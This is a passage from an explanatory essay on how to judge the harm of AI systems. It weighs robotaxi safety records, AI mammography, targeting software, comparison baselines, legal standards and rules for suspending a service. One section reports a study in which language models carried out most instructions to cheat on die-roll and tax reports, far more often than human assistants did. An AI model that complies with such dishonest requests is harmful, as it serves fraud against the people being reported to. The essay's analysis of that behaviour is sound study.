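Training may help people resist wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and compared them with young, university-educated members of the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of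 rounds, but that figure is probably far too high. The number of rounds analyzed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right.

Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people penalize algorithms for mistakes they forgive in other people (summarized in *Human aversion?*, 2025). According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), the aversion is often stronger among experts, which may help explain why clinicians in Nairobi ignored so many valid alerts.

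When a study finds little sign of automation bias, the AI may have had little influence of any kind. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's report on the patient wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors who received the report evidently weren't copying the chatbot, but they may have been ignoring it.

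### What people ask a machine to do

Comparisons of harm usually assume that people want the same thing done whether a person or a machine does it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point they reported. An honest report paid 35 cents and a report of all sixes paid 60.

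Vaguer instructions to a machine made it easier for people to cheat without spelling out the lie. When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to write rules telling a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. The share fell to about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

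The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human assistant or a language model. Participants asked humans and models to cheat about equally often, though in a second experiment, on declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from the models. Compliance differed much more than the requests did. Human assistants carried out about 25 to 40 of every 100 instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to obey, while the models carried out about 60 to 95.

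The stakes were a few cents and the models are now old, so the percentages won't transfer to a hospital or an army. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also provides some evidence in the other direction, reporting more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game about averting a shared loss. Still, none of the studies in the table would detect a change in what people ask for. Such a change seems most likely in targeting, because an officer who asks software for as many targets as possible never has to name a particular house, and the software has no conscience that would make it refuse.

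### One fault, many copies

Human errors are mostly scattered, while software repeats its errors wherever it runs, so a human system and a software system that cause the same average harm can have very different worst years.

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 5% chance of a bad year, in which it misses 20 extra cancers. Together they miss an average of 100 extra cancers a year. If the hospitals' bad years are independent, the total exceeds 200 in only about one year in 90. If all 100 run the same software and fail together, the average is still 100, but 19 years in 20 have no extra misses and the other has 2,000.

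Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If σ is the spread of yearly misses at one hospital, *n* is the number of hospitals and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the spread of the national total is

$$\text{SD}_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

With 100 hospitals, a correlation of just 0.1 makes the spread 3.3 times as large as it would be with independent errors. A two-year study at a few hospitals would probably miss this, because those two years would most likely be good ones.

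Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two doctors each miss 20% of cases independently, both will miss the same case only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same program, the second will probably miss the cases the first missed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems built from shared components keep failing the same people. Buying from different companies may not solve this problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

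Waymo has already had several faults of this kind. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 taxis that might drive into closed freeway construction zones. According to the federal regulator, all of them had the fault (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488, after 11 more incidents with closed lanes in under six weeks. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that nobody was hurt, but that Waymo had no fix yet and had taken its taxis off freeways.

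Cars can also fail together without a software fault. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. These requests would have been harmless on an ordinary day, but there were so many at once that replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion, as Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges.

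Human errors aren't fully independent either. Judges in one city can share a prejudice, and every officer who used the American target database could rely on the same wrong entry about the school in Minab.

### New versions

A fix changes the system, so evidence gathered on the old version may no longer apply. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its vehicles had passed stopped school buses. The company said it believed recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. Education Week (2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January and that violations continued after the update.

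The setting can change along with the software. The crash comparisons that favor Waymo exclude freeways, so they were no evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes, which became a problem once Waymo expanded.

By the calculation used earlier for road deaths, each new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it has fewer per mile than human drivers. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would cover the first distance in about a month and the second in about nine months. Few other companies drive nearly as much, so most of their versions will be obsolete before anyone can measure their worst outcomes.

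Results from older versions of a system still provide some evidence about newer ones. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has stayed near 80% as its software changed, which suggests that averages can stay stable through many updates. But a newer version isn't better in every respect. Köbis and colleagues tried six ways of warning language models not to cheat. All six usually worked on GPT-4, the oldest model, but only one usually worked on the three newer ones.

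### Who holds the records

Waymo's school-bus violations came to light partly because Austin's school buses film cars that pass them illegally, and the district sent its own count to the regulator.

Outsiders rarely have such a record. Only Tesla knows how far its cars drive with FSD on and under what conditions. Doctronic employs the doctors who judge its chatbot's prescriptions, and armies hold the logs of what their software recommended. The company or army can also influence the result through its definitions, such as Tesla's five-second window.

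Data from a party with a stake in the result can still be accurate. The IIHS researchers largely confirmed Waymo's injury results, although they had to trust the company's mileage figures. In Gaza and Iran, outsiders can't make even that partial check.

### Features that go with lower harm

Delegation should be safer when the task is narrow, the outcomes are quick and visible, the setting is stable, somebody has tested the whole workflow, and volume doesn't grow. Eight cases are too few for a statistical test, but they include some informative exceptions to this pattern.

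Breast screening fits best. The software reads only mammograms, a trial tested it the way radiologists would use it, and it doesn't affect how many women are invited. Missed cancers take longer to notice than crashes, but most that pose a near-term threat should appear within two years. Waymo has the strongest evidence of lower harm but fits less well. City driving is not a narrow task, the service keeps moving into new places, and its mileage is growing fast, though people usually notice its harms at once.

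Military targeting is a poor fit for delegation in nearly every respect. The setting changes with each war, the number of strikes grows, and nobody may ever identify the dead. Medical chatbots for the public answer almost any question and seldom receive information about what happened to the patient. In pretrial release, the task is narrow and outcomes are recorded, but only for the people judges release.

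Quick, visible outcomes look like the most useful of these features, because they let people learn when to trust the software. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they didn't.

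A tested workflow differs from the other features because testing reveals harm more than it prevents it. Careful trials in Nairobi and Wisconsin found no clear benefit to patients' health or public safety. Only testing can show that a system lowers harm, so cases with proven benefit will have this feature almost by definition.

Patrol software is the most awkward exception, because it meets every condition on the list. Its task is narrow, victims often report crimes within days, city blocks change slowly, researchers ran a randomized trial, and officers get 20 squares a day however good the predictions are. It still didn't clearly reduce crime more than the analysts did. Only about 4% of crimes happened in its squares, so even preventing every crime there would have reduced the total only slightly. Wisconsin's bail scores may have had the same limitation, if most defendants would have behaved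 the same way whatever the judge decided. A steering error, by contrast, can injure someone directly, so a better driver prevents injuries without anyone else having to act.

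## Which baseline should count

Whether a deployment is responsible depends on both its harm rate and the baseline used to judge it, so even a perfect measurement of the harm rate isn't enough to decide. People judge AI systems against at least seven baselines, and one system can meet some of them but not others.

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis at night in a town, and the taxis injure 3 people per million miles. Careful drivers cover 90% of the town's human-driven miles and injure 2 people per million. Drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cover the other 10% and injure 22 per million, so the average for human drivers is 4.

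| Baseline | In the town | Injuries per million miles | Do the taxis pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | All drivers | 4 | Yes |
| Careful and competent human | Sober, attentive drivers | 2 | No |
| Person who would actually have acted | Passengers driving themselves home, a fifth of the miles recklessly | 6 | Yes |
| Best human practice | Professionals with advanced training | 1 | No |
| Best alternative without AI | Ordinary drivers with speed limiters and alcohol locks | 2.5 | No |
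| No service | Nobody makes the trip | 0 | No |
| Fixed limit | A number the council chose | 3.5 | Yes |

### The case for each baseline

Waymo and the IIHS both use the average human driver. This is the easiest baseline to measure, and beating it reduces injuries if the taxis replace a typical mix of driving. But they may not. If *r* is the reckless share of the miles they replace, the people who would have driven those miles would have injured

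$$2(1-r) + 22r = 2 + 20r$$

people per million miles. This equals the taxis' rate of 3 when *r* is 5%. If the taxis mostly attract careful drivers, so that *r* is below 5%, they raise injuries despite beating the average.

Whether harm fell therefore depends on who would actually have driven. The Nairobi trial used this kind of baseline, comparing clinical officers who had AI with officers who didn't. This baseline suits places with few doctors, where rejecting a tool because a specialist would do better may leave patients worse off. But using it to judge responsibility rewards neglect, for example by an army that lets its targeting expertise decline.

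Using best human practice as the baseline avoids that problem. Patients can reasonably object to mistakes that good clinicians already know how to avoid. The Swedish screening trial came close to this baseline by comparing AI with two radiologists. The drawback is that the best people are too scarce to help everyone, just as ten expert drivers couldn't drive a whole town home.

The best non-AI alternative may not need better people. In the invented town, speed limiters and alcohol locks would prevent more injuries than the taxis. But the town could have both, because the taxi company wouldn't otherwise have spent its money on speed limiters. The comparison matters more when one organization has to choose between options, as when a defense ministry could spend the same budget on targeting software or on analysts who check targets.

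When nobody would otherwise have acted, the right comparison is with no service at all. This comparison often favors medical AI, since a patient who can't renew a prescription may go without a drug they need. It counts against self-driving taxis on trips people take only because the taxis exist. In war, the alternative to a strike that software recommends is often no strike.

A fixed limit doesn't loosen when human performance gets worse. The original 2022 text of the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate. Officials derived the limit from current accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so it is still partly a human baseline. Compliance is also hard to verify. By the calculation used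 earlier for road deaths, a company would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show that it met the limit, more than three times as far as Waymo has driven.

### Careful and competent drivers in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with them than without them. British law already holds human drivers to the careful and competent standard, as the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes.

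The government published draft safety principles under the Act in June 2026. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), rejects the average driver as a standard because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk. Britain's law reform bodies had earlier offered a choice between the average driver, the careful and competent driver, and a driver who never causes an accident. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

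The draft sets no numerical target. Officials expect British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results in the next few years, and crash figures arrive only after a vehicle is on the road. Officials plan to test behavior, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, assuming that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be just as safe.

This assumption may not hold, because a person who passes a driving test also has ordinary knowledge that examiners don't need to check. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that drove into wet concrete. Another hit a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over. Software could handle every hazard on an examiner's list and still make mistakes like these.

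The phrase "careful and competent driver" can also mean very different things. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test that defines such a driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. That is closer to best human practice than to the British courts' standard of an ordinary motorist.

A new UN regulation on automated driving uses the same standard, but it isn't yet in force. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, and UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. However, a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

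A UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's rules already contain a similar test. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. Although neither defines "risk" or "safety", both accept that some risk will remain, which matters because a company can't satisfy a law that demands no risk.

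### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a stricter standard can cost lives, which is the main argument for deploying AI as soon as it beats the average human. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modeled American road deaths under 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
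| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs about 520,000 lives in this comparison. Early release also saved more lives over the long term in every other future they examined. (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.)

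The size of the loss depends on the assumption that self-driving cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, so that delaying their release also slows their improvement. Waymo's experience suggests that they can improve without mass sales. Its taxis reached an injury crash rate about 80% lower than that of average drivers while covering a tiny share of American mileage. If small fleets and simulation can make cars that safe within a few years, a strict standard would lead to far fewer deaths than a 20-year delay.

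Early failures could also destroy public trust. Kalra herself thinks that the right time to release the cars is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash could halt the whole industry. Suppose early release has a chance *q* of causing such a severe backlash that the cars never save anyone. It still saves more lives on average than waiting if

$$1.1(1-q) > 0.58$$

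which is true as long as *q* is below about 47%. This calculation is generous to waiting, because it assumes that late release carries no risk of a backlash.

The robotaxi that dragged the pedestrian belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. The crash ended one company's service without stopping the industry, since Waymo kept expanding, but one case can't show how likely a wider backlash is.

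The reply about drunk drivers is harder to answer. In the invented town, the taxis are 25% safer than the average driver but 50% more dangerous than a careful one. A careful mother who switches to the taxis puts her children at greater risk, even though the advertisement that the taxis are "safer than human drivers" is true. Kalra and Groves could fairly answer that the people drunk drivers kill matter as much as her children do. If the taxis replace enough drunk driving, letting them operate still saves lives, but the company should not tell careful drivers that switching will make them safer.

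### How much safer people want machines to be

Few people say they would accept a machine only slightly better than the average person. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a driver would have to be for them to accept a ride. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

This partly reflects how highly people rate their own driving. The typical respondent thought that accidents would fall by 66% if everybody drove as they did, and those who rated themselves highest wanted the most safety from self-driving cars. *Safer than the average human* found that most drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before the cars were even allowed on public roads.

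Distrust of machines explains less of the demand than one might expect. Shariff and colleagues asked half of their respondents about a human ride-share driver instead, and these respondents also demanded a high level of safety. They were significantly more willing to ride with the human only when the driver was at least 75% safer than average.

*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports that people surveyed in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones in terms of deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Further experiments traced people's lower acceptance of equally safe self-driving cars more to a lack of trust than to fear.

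These survey answers would make a poor legal standard, because they would also rule out human driving. South Korea's road death rate was about eight times the rate that half the Korean respondents would accept from human-driven cars. People evidently tolerate much more risk in practice than they say they would accept.

The demand for extra safety is still reasonable in one respect, because a driver accepts a risk that she partly controls and benefits from, while a company that puts driverless cars on her street chooses the risk for her and earns money from it. People outside the car may also judge the technology differently. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favorably than drivers did. A standard based only on what passengers want would leave out the views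 of people outside the car.

### Harm that moves to other people

Total deaths can fall while some people face more danger. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve all road deaths but double deaths among pedestrians. If a country has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, the total falls to 50, but pedestrian deaths rise to 40. The overall drop in Waymo's injury crashes could not by itself rule out such a shift, but its record shows none, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell by more.

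Someone who cares only about total deaths could reply that banning these cars would lead to 50 more deaths a year, and that human drivers already endanger pedestrians unfairly. That is a serious argument against a ban, but the company could instead make its cars slow down near pedestrians, which might keep most of the benefit without the extra pedestrian deaths.

Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints, only one of which is lower total harm. The British draft includes a constraint of this kind, that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", though "disproportionate" still permits some increase. Koopman and Widen also count indirect harm. Robotaxis exactly as safe as human drivers could still raise deaths by attracting passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

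Checking each group separately can lower total harm as well as protect minorities. Suppose a diagnostic AI cuts a clinic's error rate from 10% to 5% for nine-tenths of its patients but raises it from 10% to 15% for the rest. The overall rate falls to 6%. If the clinic uses the AI only for the patients it helps, the overall rate falls further, to 5.5%, and no group does worse than before.

Many of the people at risk also have no say in the decision. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, and a patient can often refuse AI screening, but a cyclist sharing the road and a family living beside a military target have no such choice. Human drivers also endanger cyclists without their consent, so this objection doesn't favor humans in general. But it does mean an elected government, rather than the company, should decide how much risk bystanders bear.

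### Germany's positive balance of risks

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that the state should not license an automated system unless it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a standard the commission called a positive balance of risks. The commission also limited what this comparison can justify. It did not say whether "human driving" meant the average driver or a careful one.

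The commission also held that software must not choose victims by age or sex, that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others, and that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

These rules seem to conflict with the positive balance. If driverless cars kill 500 people who would otherwise have lived but save 2,500 who would have died, licensing them trades some lives for others. The commission faced a similar problem with software that minimizes casualties in a crash, and compared such software to a vaccine. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so getting vaccinated is in everyone's interest. The commission accepted the software on the condition that it lowers the risk equally for every road user.

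That reasoning could justify licensing cars that make everyone safer. It does not work in Koopman and Widen's example, where someone who walks everywhere knows in advance that the cars will put her in more danger.

The commission also thought that introducing automated cars might be a moral duty if they prevented enough harm. But it thought a general gain in safety was not enough to justify forcing people to give up driving and use them.

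### Responsibility and the right to a human decision

A good overall safety record doesn't excuse a careless mistake. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still liable for leaving a swab inside the next one. Koopman and Widen describe a carmaker that programs its cars to roll through stop signs when the way looks clear. This might lower the overall crash rate by preventing some rear-end collisions, but the maker could still be liable if a car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

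The German commission would shift responsibility from the driver to the companies that make and run the system, and to the public bodies responsible for roads and rules. It compares automated cars to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent it. This leaves some victims with nobody to blame. A guaranteed insurance payment could compensate them, though it would give the company less reason to find and fix the fault unless its premiums rose.

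Some people think a human should make certain decisions however accurate the machine is, as in the objection from dignity in war. A defendant facing jail has a more practical reason to want a human judge, who can listen to an explanation that no programmer anticipated and give reasons that a higher court can review. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

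But a hearing is little comfort to someone a judge wrongly jails, and many defendants might prefer whichever process is more likely to free them. A court could offer both protections by allowing detention only when the judge favors it and the risk score is high. Fewer people would go to jail needlessly, but some of those released would commit new crimes.

### Existing duties in war and medicine

An attack can be illegal under the laws of war even if it was more careful than most. Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically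 possible in the circumstances, so the law requires less of a commander under fire than of one who has months to plan.

This duty is close to the baseline of the best available alternative, with or without AI. If a quick automatic check against public maps would have revealed the school in Minab, a low error rate across the rest of the campaign doesn't excuse skipping the check. The duty can also favor AI, since an army may be legally required to use software that reliably detects civilians its analysts miss.

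In medicine, the standard of care is usually what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances. English courts generally don't find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible. This standard is less demanding than best practice but stricter than matching the average error rate, because that average includes careless mistakes. Courts also apply it to the care of an individual patient, so a hospital can't defend a negligent use of AI by showing that the software does well overall.

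The standard can rise as technology improves. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios weren't yet standard on tugs. By the same reasoning, a hospital could one day be negligent for reading mammograms without AI. That would first require clear evidence that AI benefits patients, and the evidence on interval cancers isn't yet strong enough.

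### Who must prove the comparison

Europe and the United States assign the burden of proof differently. Nolte and colleagues describe how companies need approval before they can sell automated vehicles in Europe, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The American regulator usually has to find a defect after the vehicles are on the road. Koopman and Widen add that this regulator has not historically based its decisions on whether a vehicle lowers total risk.

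The burden of proof should fall on the developer, which has the data and earns the profit while strangers bear much of the risk. Otherwise, outsiders can spend years trying to reconstruct a comparison that the company could have published, as happened with Tesla's mileage figures.

The best argument against putting the burden of proof on AI is that doing so favors whatever people already do. Nobody had to prove that human drivers were safe enough, and they kill about 40,000 Americans a year. A fair rule would shift the burden as evidence accumulates. A new company should have to show that its cars are safe, but a city that wants to ban a service with Waymo's injury record should have to justify the ban.

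### How much evidence is enough

No company can produce crash statistics for cars that have never been on the road, so the first approval has to rely on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. After that, a regulator can let the fleet grow only as fast as the evidence does. If a company has driven *M* miles without a serious injury, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*M*. Over the next *N* miles, the expected number of serious injuries would then be at most about

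$$\frac{3}{M} \times N$$

A regulator who will accept a worst case of three injuries at each stage can let the company double its total mileage each time. Eight doublings would take it from 1 million miles to 256 million, close to Waymo's present total. If injuries occur, the regulator has to recalculate the highest plausible injury rate before allowing the next stage.

Starting small doesn't always minimize harm. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a town, and driverless cars have an 80% chance of halving that number and a 20% chance of doubling it. One year of use will show which.

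| Plan | Expected injuries over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 1,000 |
| Replace all driving and never go back | 800 |
| Replace 5% of driving for a year, then decide | 639 |
| Replace all driving, then go back after a year if injuries rise | 620 |

Full replacement has slightly fewer expected injuries than the trial if the town can reverse it. But it also has a one-in-five chance of causing 100 extra injuries in the first year, compared with five in a failed trial. Most people would probably accept 19 more expected injuries to avoid that risk.

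Being able to return to human work matters much more than starting small, and that ability is easy to lose. A hospital that has let its second readers go can't quickly return to double reading, and doctors may lose skills they no longer practice. An organization that wants the option to stop using AI has to keep paying people who can do the work.

### When to stop

A regulator should set the conditions for suspending a system before launch, when nobody yet has a bad month to explain away. It can't simply test the injury figures every month at the usual 5% threshold, because twelve independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Statisticians have methods that allow constant checking. If the baseline predicts *E* injuries by a certain date and *k* have occurred, the regulator could suspend the service when

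$$k \ln 2 - E > \ln 20$$

The left side measures how much better the record fits a doubled injury rate than the baseline rate. If the system is no more dangerous than the baseline, this rule has at most a 5% chance of ever suspending it, however often the regulator checks. For example, if the baseline predicts 4 injuries, the rule suspends the service at the 11th.

The choice of baseline also affects when the rule would suspend the taxis. In the invented town, the average driver would injure 8 people in 2 million miles, and a careful driver would injure 4. The rule would suspend the taxis after 16 injuries if the baseline is the average driver and after 11 if it is a careful driver.

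Counting injuries is too slow for some faults. A robotaxi that repeatedly passes stopped school buses should stop operating near schools before it hits a child. Waymo chose to keep its taxis running near Austin's schools. A rule agreed in advance would have taken that decision away from the company.

Current monitoring plans are less specific. The British transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how automated vehicles perform, but software can change many times in a year. The UN regulation would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report on them. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to study accidents and pass on the lessons.

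A stopping rule for targeting software would also require someone outside the chain of command to count civilian deaths reliably.
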